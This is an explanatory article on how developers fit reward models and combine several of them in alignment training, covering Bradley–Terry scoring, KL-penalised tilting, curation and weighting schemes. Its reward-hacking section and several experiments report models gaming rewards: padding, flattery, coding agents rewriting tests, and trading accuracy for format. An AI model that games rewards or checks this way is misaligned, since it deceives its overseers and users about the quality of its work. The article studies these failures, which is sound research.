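# Combining several reward models in alignment training, and what it does to a model's outputs

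## How a reward model shapes a language model

A reward model takes an output of an AI system and returns a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models in the later stages of training, once the language model can already write fluent text. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. A reward model can also be an ordinary program, such as one that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs code against a set of tests. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of reward models to select training data, to train language models, and to rank finished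 answers before a user sees one.

Alignment training, the part of training that aims to make a model behave as people want, often uses several reward models. One may score helpfulness and another safety, or several may score the same quality in the hope that their errors differ. The trained model's outputs depend on the rewards, their weights, and the step at which the developer combines the rewards. All methods of combining rewards build on how a single reward acts on a single model.

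### Fitting scores to comparisons

Judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. The raw material for a reward model is therefore usually a list of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. To turn such a list into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y a hidden reward r(y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

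P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(y₁)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))], which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

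A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

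To train InstructGPT, an early example of this method, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Two of the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When the researchers split the labellers into five groups and held one group out, the reward models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. Even a single reward model's score therefore combines the judgements of people who disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

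The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 10 to every reward leaves each probability unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since judges only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal language model. The InstructGPT team set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself, and it does not show that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another prompt with a score of 1.9. This rarely causes trouble with one reward model, but it can when a rule compares one reward model's score with another's.

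### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a constraint, this process would push the model towards whichever single answer scores highest. Developers therefore penalize the model for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new model often produces text that the base model would almost never produce.

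For a prompt x, the training objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_base(· | x)),

where π is the model in training, y is an answer drawn from it and E is the average over such answers. The number β sets the price of moving: a larger β keeps the model closer to the base. This objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exponential tilt of the base model. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Physicists know the same form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts.

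*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a one-step proof. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, equally likely under the base model, with rewards 3, 0 and 2. With β = 1 the factors are e³ ≈ 20.1, e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.4. They add up to about 28.5, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26. Other values of β spread or sharpen the result:

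| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The best model still gives answer C a quarter of the time, even though A scores higher, because the objective also penalizes moving away from the base model. At β = 1, a model that always gives A has a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10, for a total of 1.90. The unchanged base model has an average reward of 1.67 and no penalty, so its total is 1.67. The tilted model has an average reward of 2.63 and a penalty of 0.38, for a total of 2.25.

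Adding a constant to all three rewards changes nothing here either, because the extra factor cancels in Z. But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The tilt depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so two reward models with the same ranking can lead to quite different language models. This limits an argument by Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, that the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for a procedure that keeps the top-scoring answer, but not for the tilt.

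The formula describes an ideal end point that training only approaches. Z(x) sums over every possible answer, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_base(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Z terms cancel in a Bradley–Terry comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Experimenters can also approximate the tilted distribution itself by reweighting samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 base-model answers per prompt. Its β corresponds to 1/β here, a common source of confusion between papers.

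### Curation and ordinary training

A developer can also use a reward to train a model without reinforcement learning, through a method called curation. For each of many prompts, the developer samples K candidate answers from the model and uses the reward to choose one to keep. The model then trains on the kept answers exactly as it would on answers written by people. This training doesn't use the scores or the rejected candidates, so the reward affects the model only by determining which answers are in the training set.

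Practitioners call this rejection sampling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models as examples and reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 built a set of about 800,000 examples this way. Some developers draw fewer candidates. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world agents, they drew four reasoning traces per question from a model that had just been through reinforcement learning, kept those whose final answer passed the check that had served as the reward, and used them to retrain from an earlier checkpoint. Curation can also happen without a developer directing it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes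 the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collected only the enlarged pictures.

The rule for keeping candidates varies. The simplest keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Another pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the best overall; in Lambert's example with five prompts, this rule keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. It also compares scores across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training gives no warrant for. Theoretical work mostly assumes a softer rule, the Bradley–Terry choice among K candidates:

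P(keep y_k) = exp(r(y_k)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K))].

Here a weaker candidate sometimes wins, as it does with human judges. With K = 2 and the three answers above, both draws are sometimes the same answer, which then survives whatever its score. Across all possible pairs, A makes up 0.49 of the survivors, B 0.15 and C 0.37. The shift is smaller than under the tilt because, as Ferbach and colleagues show, one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most K. As K grows, the survivors' distribution approaches the exponential tilt with β = 1, which gives 0.71 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.26 for C. A further round starts from the retrained model and sharpens the distribution again.

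### Reward hacking

Both routes raise the measured reward, which is only a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while the true objective gets worse. According to the paper, high scores go along with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the language model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's data, where the score depends mostly on surface features. The results include padded answers, flattery and, in coding agents, rewritten tests. Lambert adds the repetition of rare words that happen to score well, and an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o that endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. *Correlated Proxies* (2024)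 defines hacking as optimising the measured reward in a way that leaves the true reward below the base model's level. In its traffic simulation, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still.

Better reward models reduce reward hacking, but theory suggests they are unlikely to eliminate it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible ways of behaving, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. The KL penalty also offers less protection than it appears to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model to represent true quality. In these experiments, the penalty could limit how far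 the model moved from the base model, but at a given KL distance it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

### More than one reward

M reward models r₁, r₂, …, r_M have positive weights q₁, q₂, …, q_M that add up to one. With two reward models, the weights are q for r₁ and 1 − q for r₂. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use q as a sampling weight, the probability that r₁ is the reward used when selecting a candidate. It may reflect the relative size of two groups of users, or a decision about how much influence each group should have.

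Suppose r₁ scores answers A, B and C as 3, 0 and 2, r₂ scores them as 0, 3 and 2, and the weights are equal. A developer can use these scores in three ways.

- **Merging scores.** The developer averages the two rewards and trains on the result. The averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so C comes first, although neither reward model puts it there.
- **Discounting uncertain scores.** Here r₁ and r₂ count as two readings of one hidden quality, and disagreement between them is a sign of error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, analyse several such rules, the harshest of which takes the lowest score. That leaves A and B with 0 and C with 2, a much wider lead than the average gives it.
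- **Drawing one reward at a time.** Chance picks r₁ or r₂ for each selection, and the chosen reward decides alone. A is the favourite in about half of the selections and B in the other half. C is never the favourite, and it survives only as a frequent second choice.

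## Deciding what the several rewards stand for

Suppose one reward model scores an answer 9 out of 10 and another scores it 1. If both models measure the same thing, at least one is badly wrong. If one measures helpfulness and the other safety, both may be right, because the answer could be clear instructions for something dangerous. If developers fitted each model to the choices of a different group of people, both may also be right, because one group likes the answer and the other doesn't. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a developer has to know what they measure before deciding whether to merge them, discount them or use them in turn.

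### Why developers use several rewards

One reason to combine rewards is that a chatbot needs different scorers for different kinds of work. Programmed checks work for mathematics and code, but they can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift from programmed checks towards language models as judges. The models score answers against a weighted list of written criteria, called a rubric, in fields where nobody can define a correct answer.

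Different scorers also make different mistakes. Zhong and colleagues compare two kinds of reward model for mathematical reasoning. An outcome reward model judges a solution by whether it reaches the correct answer, so it can pass a solution that got there by faulty steps. A process reward model scores each step, but human labels for single steps are expensive and automatic labels are less reliable. A developer might use both, hoping that one catches errors the other misses.

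Finally, people want more than one thing from an answer, and they don't all want the same things.

### Several readings of one target

Outcome and process scores are both meant to measure how sound a solution is. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) study the general case in *Steered Not Stirred*. They assume a true reward, such as human judgement or laboratory measurement, that is too expensive to consult for every output, and several cheap substitutes that each capture part of it. For image generators, the substitutes include scores for beauty, match to the request, and predicted human preference. In molecular design, they include checks of physical plausibility and machine-learned models of how atoms interact, which stand in for experiments.

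Here the developer wants to recover the hidden reward, and satisfying each substitute is only a means to that end. When the scores are instead goals in their own right, a sensible first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The remaining answers form the Pareto set. Sargood and colleagues show that when the scores are only measurements of a hidden reward, the best answer can lie outside this set.

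Two reward models might score explanations of a medical test result, one responding to the amount of detail and the other to how confident the explanation sounds. Both scores would track quality up to about 6, but above that, extra detail would be padding and extra confidence would be overstatement.

| Explanation | Detail score | Confidence score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 4 | 5 | 5 |
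| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Padded | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The padded explanation beats the balanced one on both scores, so a search for unbeaten answers discards the balanced one, which is the best answer. Averaging the scores also favours the padded explanation, by 7.5 to 6, as does taking the lower of the two scores, by 7 to 6. Every rule under which a higher score always counts in an answer's favour will rank the padded explanation first. To recover the balanced one, a developer needs some direct judgements of quality and a rule that can count a very high score against an answer. Sargood and colleagues learn such rules from a small set of direct judgements, though they point out that no rule can supply information that the scores don't contain.

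If the scores measured two qualities that people wanted without limit, the padded explanation would be better. The same would be true if the scores recorded the wishes of two groups, because both groups would prefer the padded one.

The best answer can also lose on both readings by chance. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by one unit, and each reading of each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. B then outscores A on a single reading about 24% of the time, on both of two readings about 6% of the time, and on all five of five readings less than 0.1% of the time. Extra readings therefore protect well against chance errors. They don't help with the padded explanation if the new reward models also reward extra detail, which is likely when their developers trained them on similar data. Later methods that treat disagreement within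 a reward ensemble as a sign of error can detect chance errors but not a mistake that all the models share, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

### Several qualities in one answer

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of two qualities that developers want together. The judgements about each can come from different sources. Zhong and colleagues describe the 2022 work that introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which people judged helpfulness and a language model judged harmlessness. The developers trained one reward model on the combined labels, so they merged the two qualities before that model produced any scores.

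A low score on one quality is a defect that a high score on another may not make up for. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two answers that a plain sum scores equally, one satisfactorily helpful but dangerously harmful and the other acceptable on both counts. A plain sum also gives as much credit for improving a score that is already good enough as for raising one that is unacceptably low.

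Adding up scores for different qualities can go wrong even when each score is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with three rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for the required format and one for keeping to a length limit. Each ran from 0 to 1, and the training signal was their sum. In one run, the model learned to meet the format and length requirements while getting more answers wrong. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total leaves the format and length rewards, which together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2.

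The sum encourages this because a wrong answer in the right format and of the right length earns 2 points, while a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns 1. Format and length are also easier to learn, so they improve first, and once nearly all the sampled answers are short and wrong, training has few correct ones to reinforce. For one of the two models in the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. The other, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, rose from 8.5% to 15.9% under the same equal weights, so a fixed sum doesn't always reduce accuracy. The risk seems greatest when a model already has a hard skill and can gain points more easily in other ways.

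When one quality is a precondition for the others, a developer can require it instead of adding its score to theirs. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends this for training that combines a programmed check of code with a model judge. If the code fails the check, the judge's score is set to zero too, so a well-written program that breaks a basic rule gets no reward. The paper also advises developers to use the programmed check for any rule it can enforce exactly, and to include the same rules in the judge's instructions so that the two scorers don't conflict.

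### Groups who want different answers

Suppose people ask a chatbot why their laptop is slow. Half want two lines telling them what to click, and the other half want an explanation of what is using the memory and how to stop it happening again. A developer trains a separate reward model on each group's preferences. The first reward model scores the short answer high and the long answer low, and the second does the opposite.

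Neither reward model is mistaken, and the low scores don't come from a defect that better writing could fix. A medium-length answer might satisfy both groups moderately well, or it might be too long for one and too shallow for the other. The developer could also train a model that sometimes gives the short answer and sometimes the long one. The better choice depends on how the groups feel about compromise. How much weight each group should have is a question of fairness, which measurement can't settle.

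Sometimes users can settle the matter by saying what they want. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, does something like this with how much its models reason before answering. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models with different length penalties, then combined them into one model with three settings, from quick replies to the most extended reasoning. Since the setting is part of the request, the model doesn't need one length that suits everybody. This works only when the developer knows what the groups disagree about and users can say which option they prefer.

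### Telling the cases apart

A developer can first ask whether the scores would agree if measurement were perfect. If so, the rewards are measurements of the same thing. If not, the developer can ask whether one person could consistently agree with both scores. One person can think an answer is both helpful and dangerous, so those rewards stand for two qualities. If the score depends mainly on who gives it, the rewards stand for different groups of people.

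Collecting more data is a useful test only if it is the right kind of data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They could all have had the same taste but judged unreliably. If each independently chose the better answer 84% of the time, any two would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of comparisons. The agreement rate would also be 73% if every labeller was perfectly reliable but 16% of them had the opposite taste. Real labellers probably fall somewhere in between.

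If each person votes only once on a pair of answers, collecting more votes won't show whether an 84 to 16 split comes from unreliable labellers with a shared taste or reliable labellers with different tastes. The vote would settle at the same split in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn the same gap of log(84/16) ≈ 1.66 between the two answers. Testing the reward model on new labellers wouldn't help much either if the new group had the same mixture of tastes. Asking the same people to judge the pair again after they had forgotten their first choice would distinguish the two explanations. Unreliable labellers with a shared taste would repeat their earlier choice 73% of the time, while reliable labellers with different tastes would always repeat it.

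A model judge programmed with a rubric raises a similar problem, because the judge may apply the rubric badly or the rubric may describe the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these failures by comparing the judge used in training with a panel of judges from other model families. A better judge would help when the panel rejects answers that the training judge accepted. But if the panel also accepts answers that are poor, the rubric is at fault, and more accurate scoring would only train the model more reliably toward the wrong target.

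Real systems often involve more than one of the three cases. A developer might combine the result of three safety classifiers, which all measure the same quality, with a helpfulness score, which measures another. Users may also disagree about what counts as safe. A single list of weights over all four scores would hide these differences.

### What laboratories do

Recent technical reports describe pipelines with many rewards, but most of these rewards never score the same answer, because the developers sort prompts by task and send each one to the scorer for that task.

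Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a main reinforcement-learning stage that uses both programmed checks and learned reward models, with each prompt going to the scorer assigned to it. For competitive programming, the system runs the model's code on a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. The description of this stage doesn't give the share of prompts that went to each scorer or identify a separate safety classifier.

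For the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia then trained several specialists from the same checkpoint and used them as teachers for the final model, the student. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt gives the probability it would have assigned to each word or word fragment. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method, called on-policy distillation, uses no reward scores. The rewards were used earlier to train the teachers, and the developer sets the balance between the teachers by choosing how many prompts each one gets.

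| Teacher | Training tasks and rewards | Prompts, stage 1 | Prompts, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Complete terminal, software and search tasks | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | Mostly science; a model judge checks answers, and tests check code | 25% | – |
| Alignment | Chat; a reward model scores answers on written criteria | 20% | 30% |
| Vision tool use | Correct answers, with penalties for malformed or repeated tool calls | 15% | 20% |
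| Vision reasoning | Charts, documents and geometry; programmed checks | – | 20% |
| Video | Questions about videos and object tracking; programmed checks | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | No further training; holds the student near its starting point | 5% | 10% |

Nvidia used two stages because some skills improved within a few steps and then declined, while others, including chat, improved slowly. The prompt shares therefore reflect how fast each skill is learned, not only how much Nvidia values it.

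DeepSeek reports a similar design for DeepSeek-V4. It trained specialist models with rule-based checks or test cases where the task allowed them. For tasks that are hard to verify, it replaced reward models that output a single number with a language model that judges answers using a rubric. The judge is the same network as the model in training, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judging together. This requires fewer human labels, but a blind spot in the model could affect both an answer and the judgment of that answer. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialists into one model, a step that replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for its previous model.

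The training objective in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum of KL divergences,

minimise w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + … + w_N · KL(π ‖ π_N),

where π is the student and π₁ to π_N are the specialists. The weights usually depend on the importance of each specialist, but the section that defines them doesn't give their values. If every specialist applied to every prompt and the weights added up to one, the best student would give each answer a probability proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · π_N^w_N. For specialists that are exponential tilts of the same base model with the same β, this product is exactly the tilt by the weighted average of their rewards. Distilling them together would then amount to averaging the scores. DeepSeek intends something different, with the student following the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

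Other reports arrange their rewards in different ways, even when they come from the same company. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained first on tasks with verifiable answers, then on long software-engineering tasks, and used human feedback in a separate final stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also from Nvidia, describes a single stage that covers mathematics, code, safety, chat and instruction following, among other tasks. To train a model to write olympiad proofs, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) adopted a reward design from DeepSeek but set the weight on the model's analysis of its own proof to zero. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI instead combined verifiable rewards with the model's own assessment of its outputs against a rubric.

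Sending each prompt to one scorer avoids some of the problems with incomparable scores. Nvidia and DeepSeek use forms of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the standard version, which Yuan and colleagues also use, the algorithm divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A check that returns 0 or 1 and a judge that returns marks out of 10 then have a similar influence on training, and neither score has to mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. The tasks still compete because they all change the same model's parameters, but a developer can adjust the balance between them by changing the mix of prompts.

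Choosing how to combine rewards is harder when they score the same answer. Nvidia's alignment teacher averages the scores for the separate criteria in a rubric, so good scores on most criteria can hide a very bad score on one. The video teacher uses stricter rules. An answer with malformed reasoning markers gets no task reward, and a preference for brevity applies only to correct answers. Reasoning of up to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) keeps the full reward, and the multiplier then falls gradually to 0.95 at 4,096 tokens and stays there. A short wrong answer to a multiple-choice question earns nothing under this rule, whereas adding the rewards together in Yuan and colleagues' experiment gave it two-thirds of the maximum.

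Nvidia and DeepSeek organise the rewards in their pipelines by task, and neither company, in describing its reinforcement learning, mentions a reward for a particular group of users. If the people who supplied preference data for chat wanted different answers, the reward model was trained on those differences as well as on their mistakes.

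## Combining the scores into one reward

When several reward models score the same answer, developers usually combine the scores in a weighted sum,

R(y) = w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) + … + w_M · r_M(y),

and train on R as if it came from a single reward model. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for helpfulness and safety look like a decision to value the two equally. They have that effect only if a point of helpfulness is worth as much as a point of safety, and nothing in the training of the two reward models makes it so.

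### Putting the scores on a common scale

Suppose that, across a model's answers to a prompt, r₁ has a standard deviation of 1, r₂ has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. Their variances add, so the equal-weight sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and 80% of it comes from r₂. The sum has a correlation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with r₁ and 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 with r₂. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the two rewards rank half of all pairs of answers in opposite orders, and the sum agrees with r₂ on 70% of those pairs. Halving the weight on r₂ would make the two rewards contribute equally to the variance of the sum.

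Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the general formula in *MO-GRPO*. The correlation between reward i and the sum is (σᵢ² + cᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ), where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is that of the sum, and cᵢ is the total of the reward's covariances with the others. A reward with a small standard deviation can therefore have an even lower correlation with the sum than in the example. If r₁ and r₂ had a correlation of −0.6, the correlation between r₁ and the sum would be −0.12, and training on the sum would tend to lower r₁ despite its equal weight.

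The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores depends on how consistently people judge the answers. If people agree more often about which answers are unsafe than about which are helpful, the safety scores will be further apart than the helpfulness scores, even if both qualities matter equally.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was an English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. The researchers attribute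 the model's emphasis on readability over accuracy to the wider spread of the readability scores.

To fix this, they standardise each score before adding, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each of K uncorrelated rewards then has the same correlation with the sum, 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two rewards. With this change, readability rose only to 0.69, accuracy rose to 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time.

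Standardising can also remove differences that the developer wanted. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan trajectories, points out that reward scales sometimes encode priorities. If a developer deducts 10 points for a collision and 1 for an uncomfortable turn, the difference is deliberate, and dividing each score by its own spread could erase it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. When a model's answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores vary little and mostly because of error, but the division makes this variation look like a real difference in quality. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved training with noisy, continuous scores but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact scores of 0 or 1. A developer can partly avoid this problem by measuring each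 reward's spread once, over the base model's answers to many prompts, and dividing by it throughout training.

### Transforming the scores before adding them

Even when the scores share a common scale, a linear sum lets a surplus on one score make up for any deficit on another. Using the lowest score as the reward prevents this, but it ignores improvements in all the other scores. Other methods transform each score before adding, so that gains count for less as the score rises.

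Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform from the Bradley–Terry model. They call an answer "good" on some property if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. The probability of that preference is σ(r − r_ref), where σ here stands for the logistic function and r_ref is the reference answer's score. They use the logarithm of this probability as the reward:

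u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements on the separate properties are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good on all of them, so the sum behaves like a logical AND. Training on the sum with a KL penalty of strength β = 1 targets the distribution of the base model's answers, conditional on their being good on every property.

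In one of the paper's examples, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second answer's very high score offsets its poor one. The chances of being good on both properties are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The transform also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. At β = 1, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

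The independence assumption applies to judgements of a fixed answer, so it can hold even if helpful answers are more dangerous on average. It fails when two properties largely overlap. If "polite" and "respectful" mean the same thing to judges, an answer with a 70% chance of passing each has a 70% chance of passing both, but the formula gives 49%. The combined reward then gives the overlapping properties too much weight.

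The reference answer also matters, since a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero point. Wang and colleagues got worse results from applying the log-sigmoid to the raw score than from using no transform. Using the raw score amounts to setting the reference score to zero for every prompt. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because the constant cancels. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the base model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score.

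They combined the two rewards by adding the transformed scores without weights, and adjusted the balance through the references. Outputs easily exceed a low reference, so that reward soon flattens out and training concentrates on the other one. They raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile to emphasize helpfulness more.

To test the combined reward, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with models trained on weighted sums of the raw scores, reporting the best of nine weightings. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the base model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better at every KL distance from the base model, and also when they picked the best of up to 191 base-model answers. At short distances there is little reward hacking, so the gain there probably came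 from the AND effect. At longer distances the raw-score models deteriorated and the gap grew. In separate runs with a single reward, the transform also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues take their transform from economics. The Inada conditions, a standard set of assumptions about how people value goods, say that a little bread is worth an enormous amount to someone who has none, and that each extra piece is worth less than the one before. Their version has a threshold τ for an acceptable score. Below τ, the transformed score is b · (r − τ), with a slope b that makes low scores more costly. Above τ, it is

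[(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ),

where a larger γ makes the curve flatten sooner. At γ = 1 this becomes log(r − τ + 1).

The table applies both transforms to three answers that the base model finds equally likely. The reference scores and thresholds are zero, b is 2 and γ is 1. The last three columns give each answer's probability relative to the balanced answer after a tilt with β = 1.

| Answer | Scores | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid | Utility transform |
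|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 5, −1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Balanced | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent | 5, 5 | 403 | 1.27 | 4 |

Both transforms favour the balanced answer over the lopsided one and shrink the excellent answer's advantage. This helps if very high scores are mostly reward-model error, but if the excellent answer really is that much better, they remove most of the incentive to produce it.

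Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the settings in the table. They transformed the harmlessness score but not the helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it judged the first model's answers more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%. Without the steeper slope below the threshold, helpfulness fell sharply because the model began to avoid answering questions. Flattening the curve above the threshold had much less effect.

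The penalty in this experiment is steep, but extra helpfulness can offset it. An answer 3 points below the harmlessness threshold loses 6 points, which 6 extra points of helpfulness would make up. The threshold is also fixed, although the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score can shift from prompt to prompt. Zero worked best for this reward model in a search over a few settings on held-out data, which gives little reason to expect the same value to suit another model.

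### Normalising within a group of answers

GRPO, the algorithm in the Nvidia and DeepSeek pipelines, turns the rewards of a group of answers into advantages. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then normalise the total. The division can't correct for one reward varying more than another, because the one that varies more already dominates the sum.

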